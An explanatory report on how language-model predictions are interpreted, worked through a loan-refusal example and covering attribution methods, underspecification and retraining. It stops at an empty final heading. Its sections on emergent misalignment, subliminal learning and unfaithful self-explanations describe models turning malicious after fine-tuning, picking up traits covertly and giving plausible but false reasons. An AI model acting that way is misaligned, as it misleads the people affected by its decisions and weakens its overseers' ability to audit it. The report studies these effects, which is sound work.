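# Interpretability of large language model predictions and whether retraining can provide it

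## What does it mean to interpret a language model's prediction?

A large language model is a computer program that predicts how a piece of text continues. People use these models to answer questions and write software, and some organisations also use them to help make decisions about individuals, such as who gets a loan. Interpretability is the extent to which a person can understand how a model's inner workings produce its outputs. Language models are hard to interpret. A developer can print out every number inside a model and still be unable to explain a particular answer, because there are billions of these numbers and nobody chose them by hand. An obvious remedy to try is to train the model further, on better examples or towards better answers. Judging whether this would work requires some idea of how a model computes a prediction, what training changes, and what would count as understanding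 the result.

### From text to probabilities

Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each token with a vector, a long list of numbers. Nearly all current models then use the transformer design, in which the vectors pass through a stack of layers. Atakishiyev, Babiker and colleagues (2025), in *Explainability of Large Language Models*, set out the central operation, self-attention. The layer multiplies each token's vector by three matrices to get a query, a key and a value. It compares a token's query with the keys of the other tokens, turns the results into shares that add up to one, and uses the shares to take a weighted sum of the values:

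$$Z = \mathrm{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

Here Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values, and d is the length of a query. In a loan application, this step can add information from the preceding word "income" to the vector for the figure 31,000. The entries of the matrices that produce the queries, keys and values are some of the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts.

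After the last layer the model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, or logit. The softmax function converts the logits z into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Strictly, the prediction is this list of probabilities for the next token. To produce a whole sentence, software picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The software usually picks with some randomness, so the same input can lead to different outputs, as Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues (2025) point out in *Managing explanations*, a paper from the Bank for International Settlements' Financial Stability Institute.

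### Training, fine-tuning and retraining

Training starts from weights that produce nonsense. An algorithm runs the model on existing text, looks at the probability it gave to the token that really came next, and computes a loss, which is the average negative log-probability of the correct next token:

$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N} \log p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

A correct token adds about 0.1 to the sum if the model gave it a probability of 0.9, and about 4.6 if the model gave it 0.01. The algorithm then slightly adjusts every weight in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats.

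Pretraining is the long first stage of training, on a huge and varied body of text. In *Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers*, AlMarri, Marti and colleagues (2025) tested three small open models that had been pretrained on between 8 and 18 trillion tokens. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller set of examples. A bank might use a few thousand past applications, each followed by the answer it wants the model to give. Developers also fine-tune models on human judgements of which responses are better, using a reward for preferred responses instead of the correct next token. Retraining is any further or repeated training that changes the weights, from brief fine-tuning to training again from scratch.

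### Why did the model refuse the loan?

Suppose a bank uses a language model to classify loan applications as "approve" or "refuse". The model outputs "refuse" for an applicant who earns £31,000 a year, has debts of £11,800, wants to borrow £12,000, and has been in their current job for eight months. The application also includes a postcode.

The applicant is invented, but the use is realistic. The framework for bank examiners from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC, 2026), a US bank supervisor, lists credit decisions first among banks' uses of AI. AlMarri and colleagues gave their three models real records from LendingClub, a US peer-to-peer lender, with 21 items per loan written out line by line. They asked the models for a probability of full repayment and a brief explanation.

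*Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (2026), a study of mortgage decisions, comes even closer to the bank's case. Its software set the logit of every token to minus infinity except for A (approve) and B (deny), which forced the model to choose between the two. The difference between the two remaining logits, M, then measures how firmly the model leans towards approval. With only two tokens left, the softmax function reduces to

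$$p(\text{approve}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-M}}$$

so a margin of 0 is an even chance and a margin of −2 is a 12% chance of approval. Say the applicant's margin is −2. If the bank's software draws at random, about 12 in every 100 identical applications will succeed, and no fact about the applicant will explain which ones. If the software always takes the likelier answer, a change in the application could move the margin from −2 to −0.5 and leave the refusal in place. For both reasons it makes more sense to explain the probability than the single word that came out. *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* tested for differences between Black and White applicants' names in the margin as well as in the decision.

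"Why did it refuse?" can then mean at least four things, and each has its own kind of answer.

One way to interpret a prediction is to identify the parts of the input that mattered. For example, the eight months in the job may have lowered the probability a lot, while the income raised it slightly. A feature attribution assigns a number to each part's contribution, most often using Shapley values, a method from game theory. A counterfactual explanation instead describes a change to the input that would have reversed the outcome, such as debts being 15% lower. Anyone who can edit the application and rerun the model can look for either kind of explanation without seeing the weights.

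An engineer might want the internal computation, meaning which parts of the model, in which layers, turned this text into a low score for "approve". Finding this out requires access to the weights. Lyu, Apidianaki and Callison-Burch (2024) warn in *Towards Faithful Model Explanation in NLP*, a survey of more than 110 explanation methods, that what a model encodes may differ from what it uses. A researcher could find the applicant's likely sex in the model's vectors even though it had no influence on the refusal. To establish that a part affected the prediction, researchers usually have to ablate it, which means removing or neutralising it and checking whether the probability changes. The same caution applies to the features that researchers extract with sparse autoencoders, which are second networks that rewrite a model's activity in a form people can label.

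The explanation may also lie in the training data. Perhaps the bank fine-tuned the model on decisions from a recession year, when its staff turned down nearly everyone new to a job. If those examples explain the model's answer, training without them would have produced different weights and a different answer. Checking this requires the training data, which a bank that buys its model from a supplier may never see.

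Last, an interpretation can be the reasons the model itself states. Asked to explain the refusal, it may write that the applicant's debts are too high relative to income. This kind of explanation is the easiest to get and to read. But the model generates it by the same next-token process as the refusal, and nothing in that process guarantees that it describes the computation behind the refusal. AlMarri and colleagues therefore treated such statements as "unverified rationales" to check against measured effects.

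All four answers can be correct at once because they address different questions, but researchers have given some more attention than others. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, used a language model to classify 617 papers on explainability from three leading machine learning conferences in 2023 and 2024. About 31% dealt with human-readable concepts inside models (a category that includes sparse autoencoders), 19% with the mechanics of internal computation, 18% with feature attribution and 2% with training data. In their small survey of 34 researchers and practitioners, however, 71% had used feature attribution.

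### One decision or the whole model

An explanation of this one refusal is called a local explanation. A global explanation describes how the model behaves across applications, for example that it rarely approves anyone with less than a year in their job. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues observe that customers mostly want local explanations, while developers, validators and regulators care more about global ones.

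Atakishiyev and colleagues give a formal version of local explanation. Let f be the model and x the application. The explanation is a simpler function g that behaves like f for inputs close to x, and the method picks the g that minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{fidelity}}(f, g; \mathcal{N}_x) + \lambda\,\Omega(g)$$

The first term measures how much g differs from f in the neighbourhood of x, written $\mathcal{N}_x$. The second penalises g for complexity, and λ sets the weight of that penalty. In the loan example, an analyst might make several hundred small changes to the application, record the probability of approval each time, and fit a formula with three or four terms to the results. The formula may be quite wrong about an applicant with different circumstances.

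A function fitted in this way is a post hoc explanation, meaning that it is produced after training, for a model that wasn't designed to be understood. The alternative is to use a simple model to make the decision. A short decision tree ("if debts exceed 40% of income, refuse") is inherently interpretable because a person can compute its output by following its rules. Moshkovitz and colleagues prefer such models where feasible, but note that language models have no known equivalent, which often leaves post hoc methods as the only option. Even a decision tree can be too large to understand. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite an estimate that people can follow only about seven rules at a time, so a tree with thousands of branches would be interpretable only in principle.

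### Two words with swapped meanings

Policy documents tend to use the term "explainability" and academic papers "interpretability", and authors disagree about whether the two mean the same thing. Lyu and colleagues use them as synonyms. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues use explainability for why a model produced an output and interpretability for how its inner workings arrived at it. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) does the reverse in *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), an extract from a risk framework now under revision, using explainability for "how" and interpretability for "why".

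Because the two bodies swap the terms, a bank that promises its supervisor "explainability" has promised a description of the mechanism under NIST's definition, but a reason for the outcome under the Financial Stability Institute's. From here on, this report uses the institute's definitions. Interpretability is the extent to which a person can understand how a model's inner workings produce its outputs. Explainability is the extent to which someone can account for a given output to a person, whether or not anyone understands the inner workings. An interpretable model is therefore explainable, but the reverse is not always true. If the bank can show that lower debts would have led to approval, it has explained the refusal to some degree, but it may still not know how the model's weights produced it.

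### When a convincing reason is the wrong one

An explanation of a model's prediction is faithful if it describes what determined the output, and plausible if people find it convincing. Explanations are often both, which makes it easy to mistake one property for the other.

Go back to the refused applicant, whose debts come to 38% of income. The model writes: "Refused because existing debts are high relative to income." A loan officer would nod at that. Now the bank runs a test. It halves the debts, leaves the rest of the form alone, and the probability of approval goes from 12% to 13%. It puts the debts back, changes only the postcode, and the probability jumps to 70%. The stated reason was plausible and unfaithful. "Because of your postcode" would be closer to the truth, though many people would find it a strange thing to decide a loan on. (Even that is incomplete, since the postcode might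 only matter for people who are new to their job.)

A convincing explanation can conceal an unacceptable reason for a prediction. Lyu and colleagues cite experiments, some of them on credit prediction, in which unfaithful explanations could hide a model's reliance on race or gender. *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026), a study of written explanations for credit decisions, argues that an ungrounded rationale can persuade people more than the correct one, because language models write fluently even when they lack the facts.

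*Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) turns the postcode test into a systematic search. A model decides 2,500 synthetic loan applications, and the search looks for factors that shift its decisions by a statistically significant amount but go largely unmentioned in its written reasoning. The second condition matters because a factor that appears in the reasoning is at least disclosed, even if it is objectionable.

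In *Measuring What LLMs Think They Do*, AlMarri, Ravaut and colleagues (2025) measured how far models' statements about their predictions diverge from the measured effects. They asked four small open models whether each numerical item in a loan record would have a positive, negative or neutral impact, then compared the replies with the direction of each item's measured effect on the same model's predictions. For loan repayment, the two agreed on between 25% and 67% of items, depending on the model and the wording of the question. Guessing would give 33%. The researchers suspect that the models were responding to the items' names, for example calling "profit" positive regardless of how the number affected their predictions.

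This evidence is suggestive but fairly limited. The experiment used only 12 items, and the models were weak at the task and far behind today's best. The questions also concerned each item in general, without reference to any application, so the experiment did not test explanations of individual decisions. It does show that a plausible statement about what drives a model can be wrong about that model, which is reason enough not to take such statements on trust.

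### How much understanding, and for whom?

Pérez-Cruz and colleagues write that a supervisor asked whether a model is explainable may have to answer "yes, to a certain extent". How explainable the model must be depends on the assessor's needs. The formula for local explanation shows one reason for this, because no value of λ is mathematically correct. A larger λ gives a shorter explanation that more people can follow but that misses more of what the model does.

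The right kind of explanation depends mainly on who wants it and what they intend to do with it. The refused applicant probably wants to learn what to change before applying again, and in many countries has some legal right to reasons. One counterfactual may be enough for them. A loan officer who can overrule the model needs some sign that it handles this case badly. The bank's validators need to know how the model treats thousands of applicants, and an engineer trying to remove the postcode effect needs to find where in the model it arises. The same document would not work for all of them. *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* makes this point about feature attributions, which are columns of signed decimals that neither loan officers nor applicants read. NIST likewise recommends fitting descriptions to the user's role, knowledge and skill.

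So calling a model "interpretable" means very little without specifying to whom and for what purpose. Much of the research does not specify this. Of the 617 papers that Moshkovitz and colleagues analysed, only 11% formally defined what their explanations were meant to achieve, and 11% included a study with users. Of the 34 people they surveyed, 44% said that not knowing how to check an explanation's quality was a difficulty in their work, and nearly a quarter had either not tested whether their explanations were faithful or had assumed that they were.

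## Why does ordinary retraining not make a model's outputs explainable?

Suppose the bank responds to complaints by retraining its loan model on more applications, with more carefully checked answers, and the new model makes fewer mistakes. It could still be no easier to explain. The loss or reward that ordinary retraining improves depends only on the outputs, not on how the model gets from an application to a probability of approval. A model with a simple, readable computation therefore has no advantage over an impenetrable one that gives the same answers.

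This matters partly because, in practice, many computations can produce the right answers, so a low loss does not identify which one the model uses.

### Three rules with the same loss

Imagine a coincidence in the bank's training data: every past applicant with missed payments also rented their home, and everyone who had always paid on time owned theirs. The correct answer is "refuse" for the renters and "approve" for the owners. Write m = 1 for missed payments and r = 1 for renting, and suppose the model's margin towards approval is

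$$M = 2 - u\,m - v\,r$$

where training sets u and v. (A language model contains no such tidy formula, but the argument doesn't depend on that.) Since m and r are equal for every applicant in the data, only the sum u + v affects the loss. Here are the probabilities of approval from three models in which the sum is 4:

| Model relies on | Renter, missed payments | Owner, always paid | Renter, always paid |
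|---|---|---|---|
| Missed payments only (u = 4, v = 0) | 12% | 88% | 88% |
| Renting only (u = 0, v = 4) | 12% | 88% | 12% |
| Both equally (u = 2, v = 2) | 12% | 88% | 50% |

The training data contain only the kinds of applicant in the first two columns. The models give identical probabilities for these applicants, and every example adds the same 0.13 to the sum used to compute the loss. Their probabilities differ for the reliable renter, who does not appear in the training data.

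The training algorithm also does not favor u or v. For every example, a small change to u alters the loss exactly as much as the same change to v, so plain gradient descent always changes both by the same amount. The difference between them therefore keeps its initial value, which is usually random. Training for longer, or on a million more applicants with the same coincidence, would lower the loss but not change that difference.

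D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, called this problem underspecification: one training procedure can return several distinct models that do equally well on test data. An older name is the Rashomon effect, after the Kurosawa film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same crime. *Rashomon in the Streets* (2025) credits the name to the statistician Leo Breiman, who noticed that equally good models gave different scores to the same input features. *Can we Agree?* (2023) defines a Rashomon set as the models whose training loss is below some threshold. If f* is the best model in a class F, and ε is a small tolerance, the set is

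$$R(\varepsilon) = \{\, f \in F : L(f) \le L(f^{*}) + \varepsilon \,\}$$

A falling loss tells the bank that its model has entered this set, and very little about which member it is.

The ambiguity goes deeper than the table suggests. Two models could agree on every possible application and still compute the answer differently, much as two people can get 408 from 17 × 24 by different methods. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) puts the general argument in terms of probability. Let o be everything an observer records, such as applications and decisions, and let z be the hidden mechanism. A hypothesis q about how the mechanism relates to the records implies

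$$p_q(o,z) = p(o)\,q(z \mid o), \qquad \sum_z p_q(o,z) = p(o)$$

Summing over the possible mechanisms gives the same p(o) for any q. Even perfect knowledge of the records therefore doesn't determine the mechanism, and more records of the same kind don't help.

### Data that separates the two facts

It might help if the bank found renters who always paid on time and owners who didn't, and added their records to the training data. Each reliable renter with the correct answer "approve" adds 2.13 to the sum for the model that relies on renting, and 0.13 for the model that relies on missed payments. Retraining will then push v towards zero, and the bank will probably end up with a better rule.

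But the bank won't know whether the model has learned to disregard renting. Perhaps all the new applications came through the bank's website, which writes dates in another format, and the model has learned to disregard renting only when dates are in that format. Its loss would be just as low as if it always disregarded renting. To find out, staff would have to repeat the postcode test with "rents" and "owns", on several kinds of application. They could run the same test on a model that nobody had retrained, so the test reveals the model's rule whether or not retraining has changed it.

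Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, built a small transformer that could count one letter in a string, then fine-tuned it to count another. In the fine-tuning data, the second count differed from the first by a constant, so a model could get every answer right by counting the old letter and adding the constant. That method fails on strings where the counts differ by any other amount.

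### Equally accurate copies, different explanations

Researchers can measure how much real models differ in this way by training the same model repeatedly with different random seeds, which fix arbitrary details such as the order of the training examples. In *Explanation sensitivity to the randomness of large language models*, Bogaert, de Marneffe and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned CamemBERT, a French language model with 110 million weights, 200 times to distinguish news articles from opinion pieces. They selected the 100 copies with the most similar accuracy, between 95.0% and 95.7%, and two short texts on which the copies agreed. They then computed a feature attribution for each copy with layer-wise relevance propagation, a method that passes the output score back through the layers to give each word a share of it.

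Identical attributions would have a correlation of 1, and random ones 0. The measured correlations were 0.13 for one text and 0.38 for the other. On a further example, two copies relied mainly on punctuation and conjunctions, while a third relied on words like "parties" and "government", which a reader would take to be quite different reasons for the prediction.

Two texts are a small sample, and some of the disagreement could be noise from the attribution method. Loncour, Bogaert and Standaert (2026) partly addressed both problems in *Sensivity of LLMs' Explanations to the Training Randomness*. In their simplest task, sentences in one class contained the name "John" and sentences in the other contained "James". A hundred copies gave nearly identical explanations, with high relevance only for the name, so the method does find a decisive word when there is one. When they replaced "James" with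 random words, leaving the second class without its own marker, agreement for that class fell to around 0.7. Explanations were also less stable for news and opinion than for separating astrophysics abstracts from mathematics ones, where the vocabulary differs more. Most loan decisions probably resemble the harder tasks, since no single word determines them.

Other results suggest that retrained copies have much in common. *On Explaining Your Explanations of BERT* (2021) found that random initialisation had a limited effect on attributions, though a larger one for longer sentences. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) compared four small language models trained from different seeds and found very similar large-scale structure. Müller, Toborek and colleagues (2023), in *An Empirical Evaluation of the Rashomon Effect in Explainable Machine Learning*, add that the choice of metric matters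 when comparing explanations. So retrained copies share a broad structure, but their differences can be large enough to change the reason a customer is given.

Retraining with a different seed can also change who is affected by a model's errors. *Your fairness may vary* (2021) studied the classification of toxic text. When only the seed changed, one language model's balanced accuracy stayed between 0.79 and 0.80, but a fairness measure ranged from 0.11 to 0.30.

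The evidence from finance comes from simpler models. In *Consistent Explanations in the Face of Model Indeterminacy via Ensembling*, Ley, Tang and colleagues (2023) trained 1,000 small neural networks that differed only in their random starting weights, using five financial datasets, several of them about credit. The explanations of similarly accurate networks were often inconsistent. They warn that periodic retraining may make this worse for customers, who could get a new reason after each update. Averaging the outputs of several networks made explanations more consistent without reducing accuracy, although a consistent explanation can still describe the computation poorly. *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (2024) compared the ten best models on each of 81 datasets. One feature ranked first in importance for some models and 11th out of 20 for others, though the models were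 almost equally accurate.

### Emergent misalignment

Two discoveries from 2025 make it hard to rely on reading the training data to work out what a model has learned.

Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each with a response that contained a security flaw. The model then began to give malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, which they called emergent misalignment. At OpenAI, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues reproduced the effect in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) and extended it to eight other subjects, including health, law and car maintenance. For each subject, they generated 6,000 questions with correct, subtly wrong and obviously wrong answers, and fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o on each type of answer. They tested the copies on 44 prompts, counting a response as misaligned if it showed an intent to harm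 or control people or promoted illegal or unethical acts.

Copies trained on correct answers stayed aligned, but those trained on wrong answers in any of the subjects became broadly misaligned. Subtle errors caused slightly more misalignment than obvious ones. When asked for quick ways to make money, a copy trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme. Reinforcement learning that rewarded wrong answers had a similar effect on another OpenAI model, o3-mini.

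In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026), models fine-tuned on medical, financial and sports data gave misaligned answers to 26.8%, 34.5% and 27.3% of prompts outside those subjects, with 1,344 answers per model. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) used OLMo 3 7B, an open model that gave aligned answers more than 95% of the time before fine-tuning. After fine-tuning on wrong advice, it gave misaligned answers more than 40% of the time.

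A model fine-tuned on bad advice about cars could learn to give bad advice only about cars, or to be malicious in general. Both fit the examples, and the examples alone don't show which one the model will learn. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff et al., 2026) cites earlier work in which the general solution was more stable and easier to reach than the narrow one. The paper also reports fine-tuning a model on risky financial advice under several learning-rate schedules. No run was clearly better aligned at a similar or lower loss, so training may favour one solution quite consistently. But a low loss doesn't show that the model is aligned, because in most of the paper's experiments misalignment grew as the loss fell. Fine-tuning on the most upvoted human answers to chemistry questions also caused some broad misalignment, though less than the most downvoted answers did.

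### Subliminal learning

A careful reader would notice wrong advice in training data, but would see nothing wrong in the data behind subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues described in 2025. van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026) repeated the basic experiment in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*. They instructed a "teacher" model to love a certain animal and had it continue lists of random numbers 30,000 times. They filtered out everything except properly formatted numbers, kept 10,000 completions, and used them to fine-tune a "student" that started from the same model as the teacher. They trained a control student on numbers from a teacher without the instruction. The first student often named the teacher's animal when asked for its favourite.

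The effect was larger for politicians. A Qwen student model whose teacher favoured Donald Trump mentioned him in about 78% of its answers, compared with 0.06% for the control. Yet a simple classifier trained to tell a panda-favouring teacher's numbers from the control numbers scored only 0.53, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

Subliminal learning is also fragile. It barely occurred in Ministral, another model in the same study, and in Qwen some animals became less popular after training on their own numbers. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) found a meaningful transfer in only one of four models with this method. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, trace much of the fragility to the way researchers usually fine-tune open models. LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, freezes each original weight matrix W₀ and trains only a small correction:

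$$W = W_0 + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

The rank r limits how complicated the correction BA can be, and α scales the correction. Transfer peaked at intermediate ranks and vanished when the researchers fine-tuned all the weights. Transfer also depended on the system prompt, the standing instruction at the start of the text. With the same system prompt in training and testing, one student named the wolf in 50.4% of answers at rank 32. Without a system prompt at test time, it did so in 12.9%, not far above the original model's 8.9%.

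These limits make subliminal learning less of a practical threat than one would expect from the headline figures. But the dependence on the prompt makes a model harder to explain, because a bank that tested its model with a slightly different prompt could miss the trait completely. A model can also change more internally than its answers show. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) trained students on numbers alone and found that their internal representations of unrelated images moved towards the teacher's trait, by 5.44% on average for animals and colours. The shift appeared even when the teacher hated the trait, although students of owl-hating teachers never named the owl as their favourite.

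An investigator would learn more by examining the teacher. In one set of experiments in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026), the strength of the teacher's preference accounted for 73.8% of the variation in how students ranked for preference transfer.

### What fine-tuning changes inside a model

Early studies found that fine-tuning mostly keeps a model's existing computation, rather than rebuilding it around the new task in a way that might be simpler. Jain and colleagues concluded that fine-tuning rarely alters a model's existing abilities and typically adds a thin "wrapper" on top of them. They could often restore the old behaviour by removing a few weights or neurons. *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (2024) looked at how models keep track of the things a text mentions. Essentially the same circuit, a small set of connected parts, did this job before and after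 fine-tuning on mathematics, but the fine-tuned models were better at using information about position.

More recent work on emergent misalignment fits this pattern. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) used sparse autoencoders to compare models' internal features before and after fine-tuning. Only 7–27% of the features shifted, and a small fraction of them made up most of the total shift. Features for sarcasm and manipulation grew stronger, while those for refusal and empathetic language grew weaker. Wang and colleagues found a "toxic persona" feature in GPT-4o that had formed before the harmful fine-tuning. Strengthening it made the original model misaligned, and suppressing it made misaligned copies behave better.

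A fine-tuned model keeps most of the original model's computation, including the parts that nobody understood. The data and starting weights also don't fully determine what fine-tuning adds. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports an experiment by Drake and Eberstadt in which low-rank fine-tuning on insecure code moved a model towards a misaligned persona, while full fine-tuning on the same data, from the same weights, did not. The contrast is imperfect, because blocking the persona direction throughout a full fine-tune still cut misalignment from 21.4% to 9.8%. Even so, a bank that asked its supplier only what data went into an update would not learn which fine-tuning method was used, which is also relevant.

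### The Guide Labs argument

In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) generalize from these problems to argue that ordinary training cannot guarantee faithful explanations. They accept that methods applied after training can succeed in principle. They work at Guide Labs, which trains its own model with interpretability built in, so they have a stake in the conclusion.

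On their definition, a faithful explanation has to meet two conditions. Under "agreement", its scores must predict what happens when someone intervenes on the model. If the explanation implies that removing the income line will change an output's logit by $\hat{\Delta}\ell$, and the measured change is $\Delta\ell$, then

$$|\Delta\ell - \hat{\Delta}\ell| \le \xi$$

for some small tolerance ξ. Under "validity", the intervention must put the model in a situation that training prepared it for. Otherwise the measured change may say more about how the model handles strange inputs than about the role of income.

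The ordinary training loss doesn't promote internal parts that correspond to human concepts, sensible behaviour when information is missing, or stated reasons that match the computation. Explanation methods assume that at least one of these properties exists, but Madsen and colleagues argue that there is no reason for them to exist. The point about missing information seems strongest for artificial blanks, such as random tokens, because a large language model has probably seen plenty of incomplete forms during pretraining.

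Madsen and colleagues also raise the Rashomon effect, in which many different models perform equally well. Even a perfectly faithful explanation describes one arbitrary member of this large set, and they cite work in which models with nearly identical accuracy had attributions of opposite sign. How much this matters depends on what the explanation is for. The refused applicant wants to know why this model refused them, and a faithful answer is still true even if other models would have used other reasons. The problem is greater for advice about the future, because Madsen and colleagues cite evidence that a counterfactual recommendation drawn from one model can fail for another that is just as good. An applicant might spend a year paying down debts and then be assessed by a retrained model that gives more weight to something else. Madsen and colleagues propose adding interpretability constraints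 to the training itself, which is no longer ordinary retraining.

### Can retraining at least remove a bad cue?

Retraining can often correct a model's behaviour. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned a model that had become misaligned after training on insecure code, and about 200 harmless examples were enough to suppress the misalignment completely on their tests. A bank that discovers its lending model is using postcodes could likewise retrain it on examples where postcode and repayment are unrelated, then check that changing the postcode no longer changes the decision.

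That would let the bank make one well-supported statement about its model. But the bank first has to know that the model uses the postcode, and learning that the postcode no longer matters doesn't show which facts do. Retraining may also have only suppressed the model's use of the postcode. Jain and colleagues found that, in the small models they studied, abilities that fine-tuning seemed to have erased came back after a few steps of further training on a related task. They warn that a developer could accidentally remove a safety measure by fine-tuning for a superficially unrelated purpose.

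### Copying the model into a simpler one

A more ambitious reply is to use retraining to replace the complicated model. In distillation, a developer trains one model, the student, to imitate another's outputs, as in the subliminal learning experiments. The student is often a smaller language model, which may be cheaper to run but is hardly more readable. To serve as an explanation, it would need to be something like a short decision tree or a formula with a few terms.

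If the bank then makes its decisions with the tree, the problem is largely solved, because the explanation describes the model in use. However, the tree is usually less accurate than the original model. Bogaert and colleagues compared their CamemBERT copies with a logistic regression on 19 features of the text, such as adjectives, negations and quotation marks. They trained the regression on the labelled articles, so this wasn't distillation, but it does indicate how much accuracy a simpler model can lose. The regression reached the same solution every time and so always gave the same explanation. It was right 88.9% of the time, with more than twice the error rate of the 100 similar copies. Adding features drawn from CamemBERT's explanations narrowed the gap but didn't close it.

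If the bank keeps the language model and uses the tree only to explain it, the tree is a post hoc explanation with the usual weaknesses. If the two agree on 95% of applications, then for the other 5% the tree gives reasons for a decision the model didn't make. Even where they agree, a tree fitted to the model's answers on past applications might split on missed payments when the model is refusing people for renting. The bank can reduce this risk by inventing applications in which only one of those two facts is true and recording the model's answers to those as well. With enough of them, the tree could become a good summary of which facts affect the model's decisions, which would be of some help to a refused applicant. But an engineer would learn almost nothing from it about how the language model computes those decisions.

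## Can a prediction be explained by the parts of the input that drove it?

A prediction can be explained to some extent by the parts of the input that drove it, without retraining the model. The difficulty is condensing the results of many runs on altered inputs into a short explanation. Several methods do this, and they can give different explanations of the same prediction.

### Shapley values

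Suppose a statement of income and a record of missed payments are the only facts on a loan application that affect the prediction of a bank's model. The bank runs the model on four versions of the form.

| Facts on the form | Probability of refusal |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.2 |
| Income only | 0.3 |
| Missed payments only | 0.6 |
| Both | 0.9 |

Together the two facts raise the probability by 0.7. Income's contribution depends on the order in which the facts are added, because it raises the probability by 0.1 on an empty form but by 0.3 on a form that already shows missed payments. The Shapley value averages a fact's contribution over every possible order. Income gets (0.1 + 0.3)/2 = 0.2 and missed payments get (0.4 + 0.6)/2 = 0.5, which add up to 0.7.

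For a set F of features, the share of feature i is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\big[f(S \cup \{i\}) - f(S)\big]$$

where f(S) is the output when only the features in S are present. The fraction is the proportion of orders in which exactly the features in S come before i.

In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) proved that, among methods that explain an output as a sum of feature scores, only Shapley values satisfy three conditions at once. The scores plus a fixed starting value must add up to the output. Absent features must score zero. If the model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before in every combination with other features, that feature's score must not fall.

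An older version of the method retrained the model on every subset of the features, which would mean over two million models for the 21 items in a LendingClub record. Lundberg and Lee's version, SHAP, keeps the one trained model and simulates a missing feature by averaging the output over other values the feature could take. The usual shortcut draws these values as if the features were independent, so it may pair a student's job history with a surgeon's income. A variant called Kernel SHAP saves time by running only a sample of the combinations and estimating all the scores together with a weighted linear regression.

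### LIME

LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?*, also fits a linear formula to altered inputs, but gives more weight to those that resemble the original. For a text, the software deletes words at random, records the model's probability f(z) for each altered text z, and weights the result by

$$\pi_x(z) = \exp\!\left(-\frac{D(x,z)^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

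Here D is the distance from the original text x, and σ sets how quickly the weight falls with distance. The software then looks for the linear function g that minimises

$$\sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\big(f(z) - g(z')\big)^2$$

where z′ lists which words are present, and only a fixed number of words may have a nonzero score.

If each missing fact halves a form's weight, the best linear fit to the same four forms gives income a score of 0.23 and missed payments 0.53. These are slightly higher than their Shapley values because the forms closest to the real application count for more. The fit predicts a refusal probability of 0.88 for the complete form, while the model gives 0.9. A different weighting rule would give different scores, and there is no correct rule.

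LIME can still expose a bad model. Ribeiro and colleagues applied it to a classifier that told posts about atheism from posts about Christianity with 94% accuracy. One of the words LIME scored highly was "Posting", which came from the message headers. It occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were about atheism. A reader can see that the classifier would do badly on texts from elsewhere without knowing how it works inside.

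### Integrated gradients

Someone with access to the weights can use gradients, which measure how fast the output changes as an input number changes slightly. But the gradient at the actual input can be misleading. Suppose the probability of refusal rises with each missed payment up to the third and then levels off. An applicant with five missed payments then has a gradient of zero for that input, even though the missed payments contributed most to the probability of refusal.

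Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, get round this by starting from a neutral baseline x′ and accumulating the gradients along a straight line to the real input x:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

For text, the baseline can replace each token's vector with zeros. The scores add up to F(x) − F(x′), and 20 to 300 gradient calculations are usually enough.

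Integrated gradients and Shapley values both have this adding-up property, yet they can disagree. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a function that returns the smaller of two numbers. With a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3), integrated gradients credit the whole output to the first number, because it is the smaller one all along the straight line from the baseline to the input. Shapley values credit each number with half. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring either answer is "somewhat subjective". They also argued that integrated gradients were the only method with certain desirable properties, but *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) reports that others found counterexamples, and gives four new sets of conditions that only integrated gradients satisfy. Such proofs help only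 if the conditions suit the question someone wants to answer.

### Counterfactual explanations

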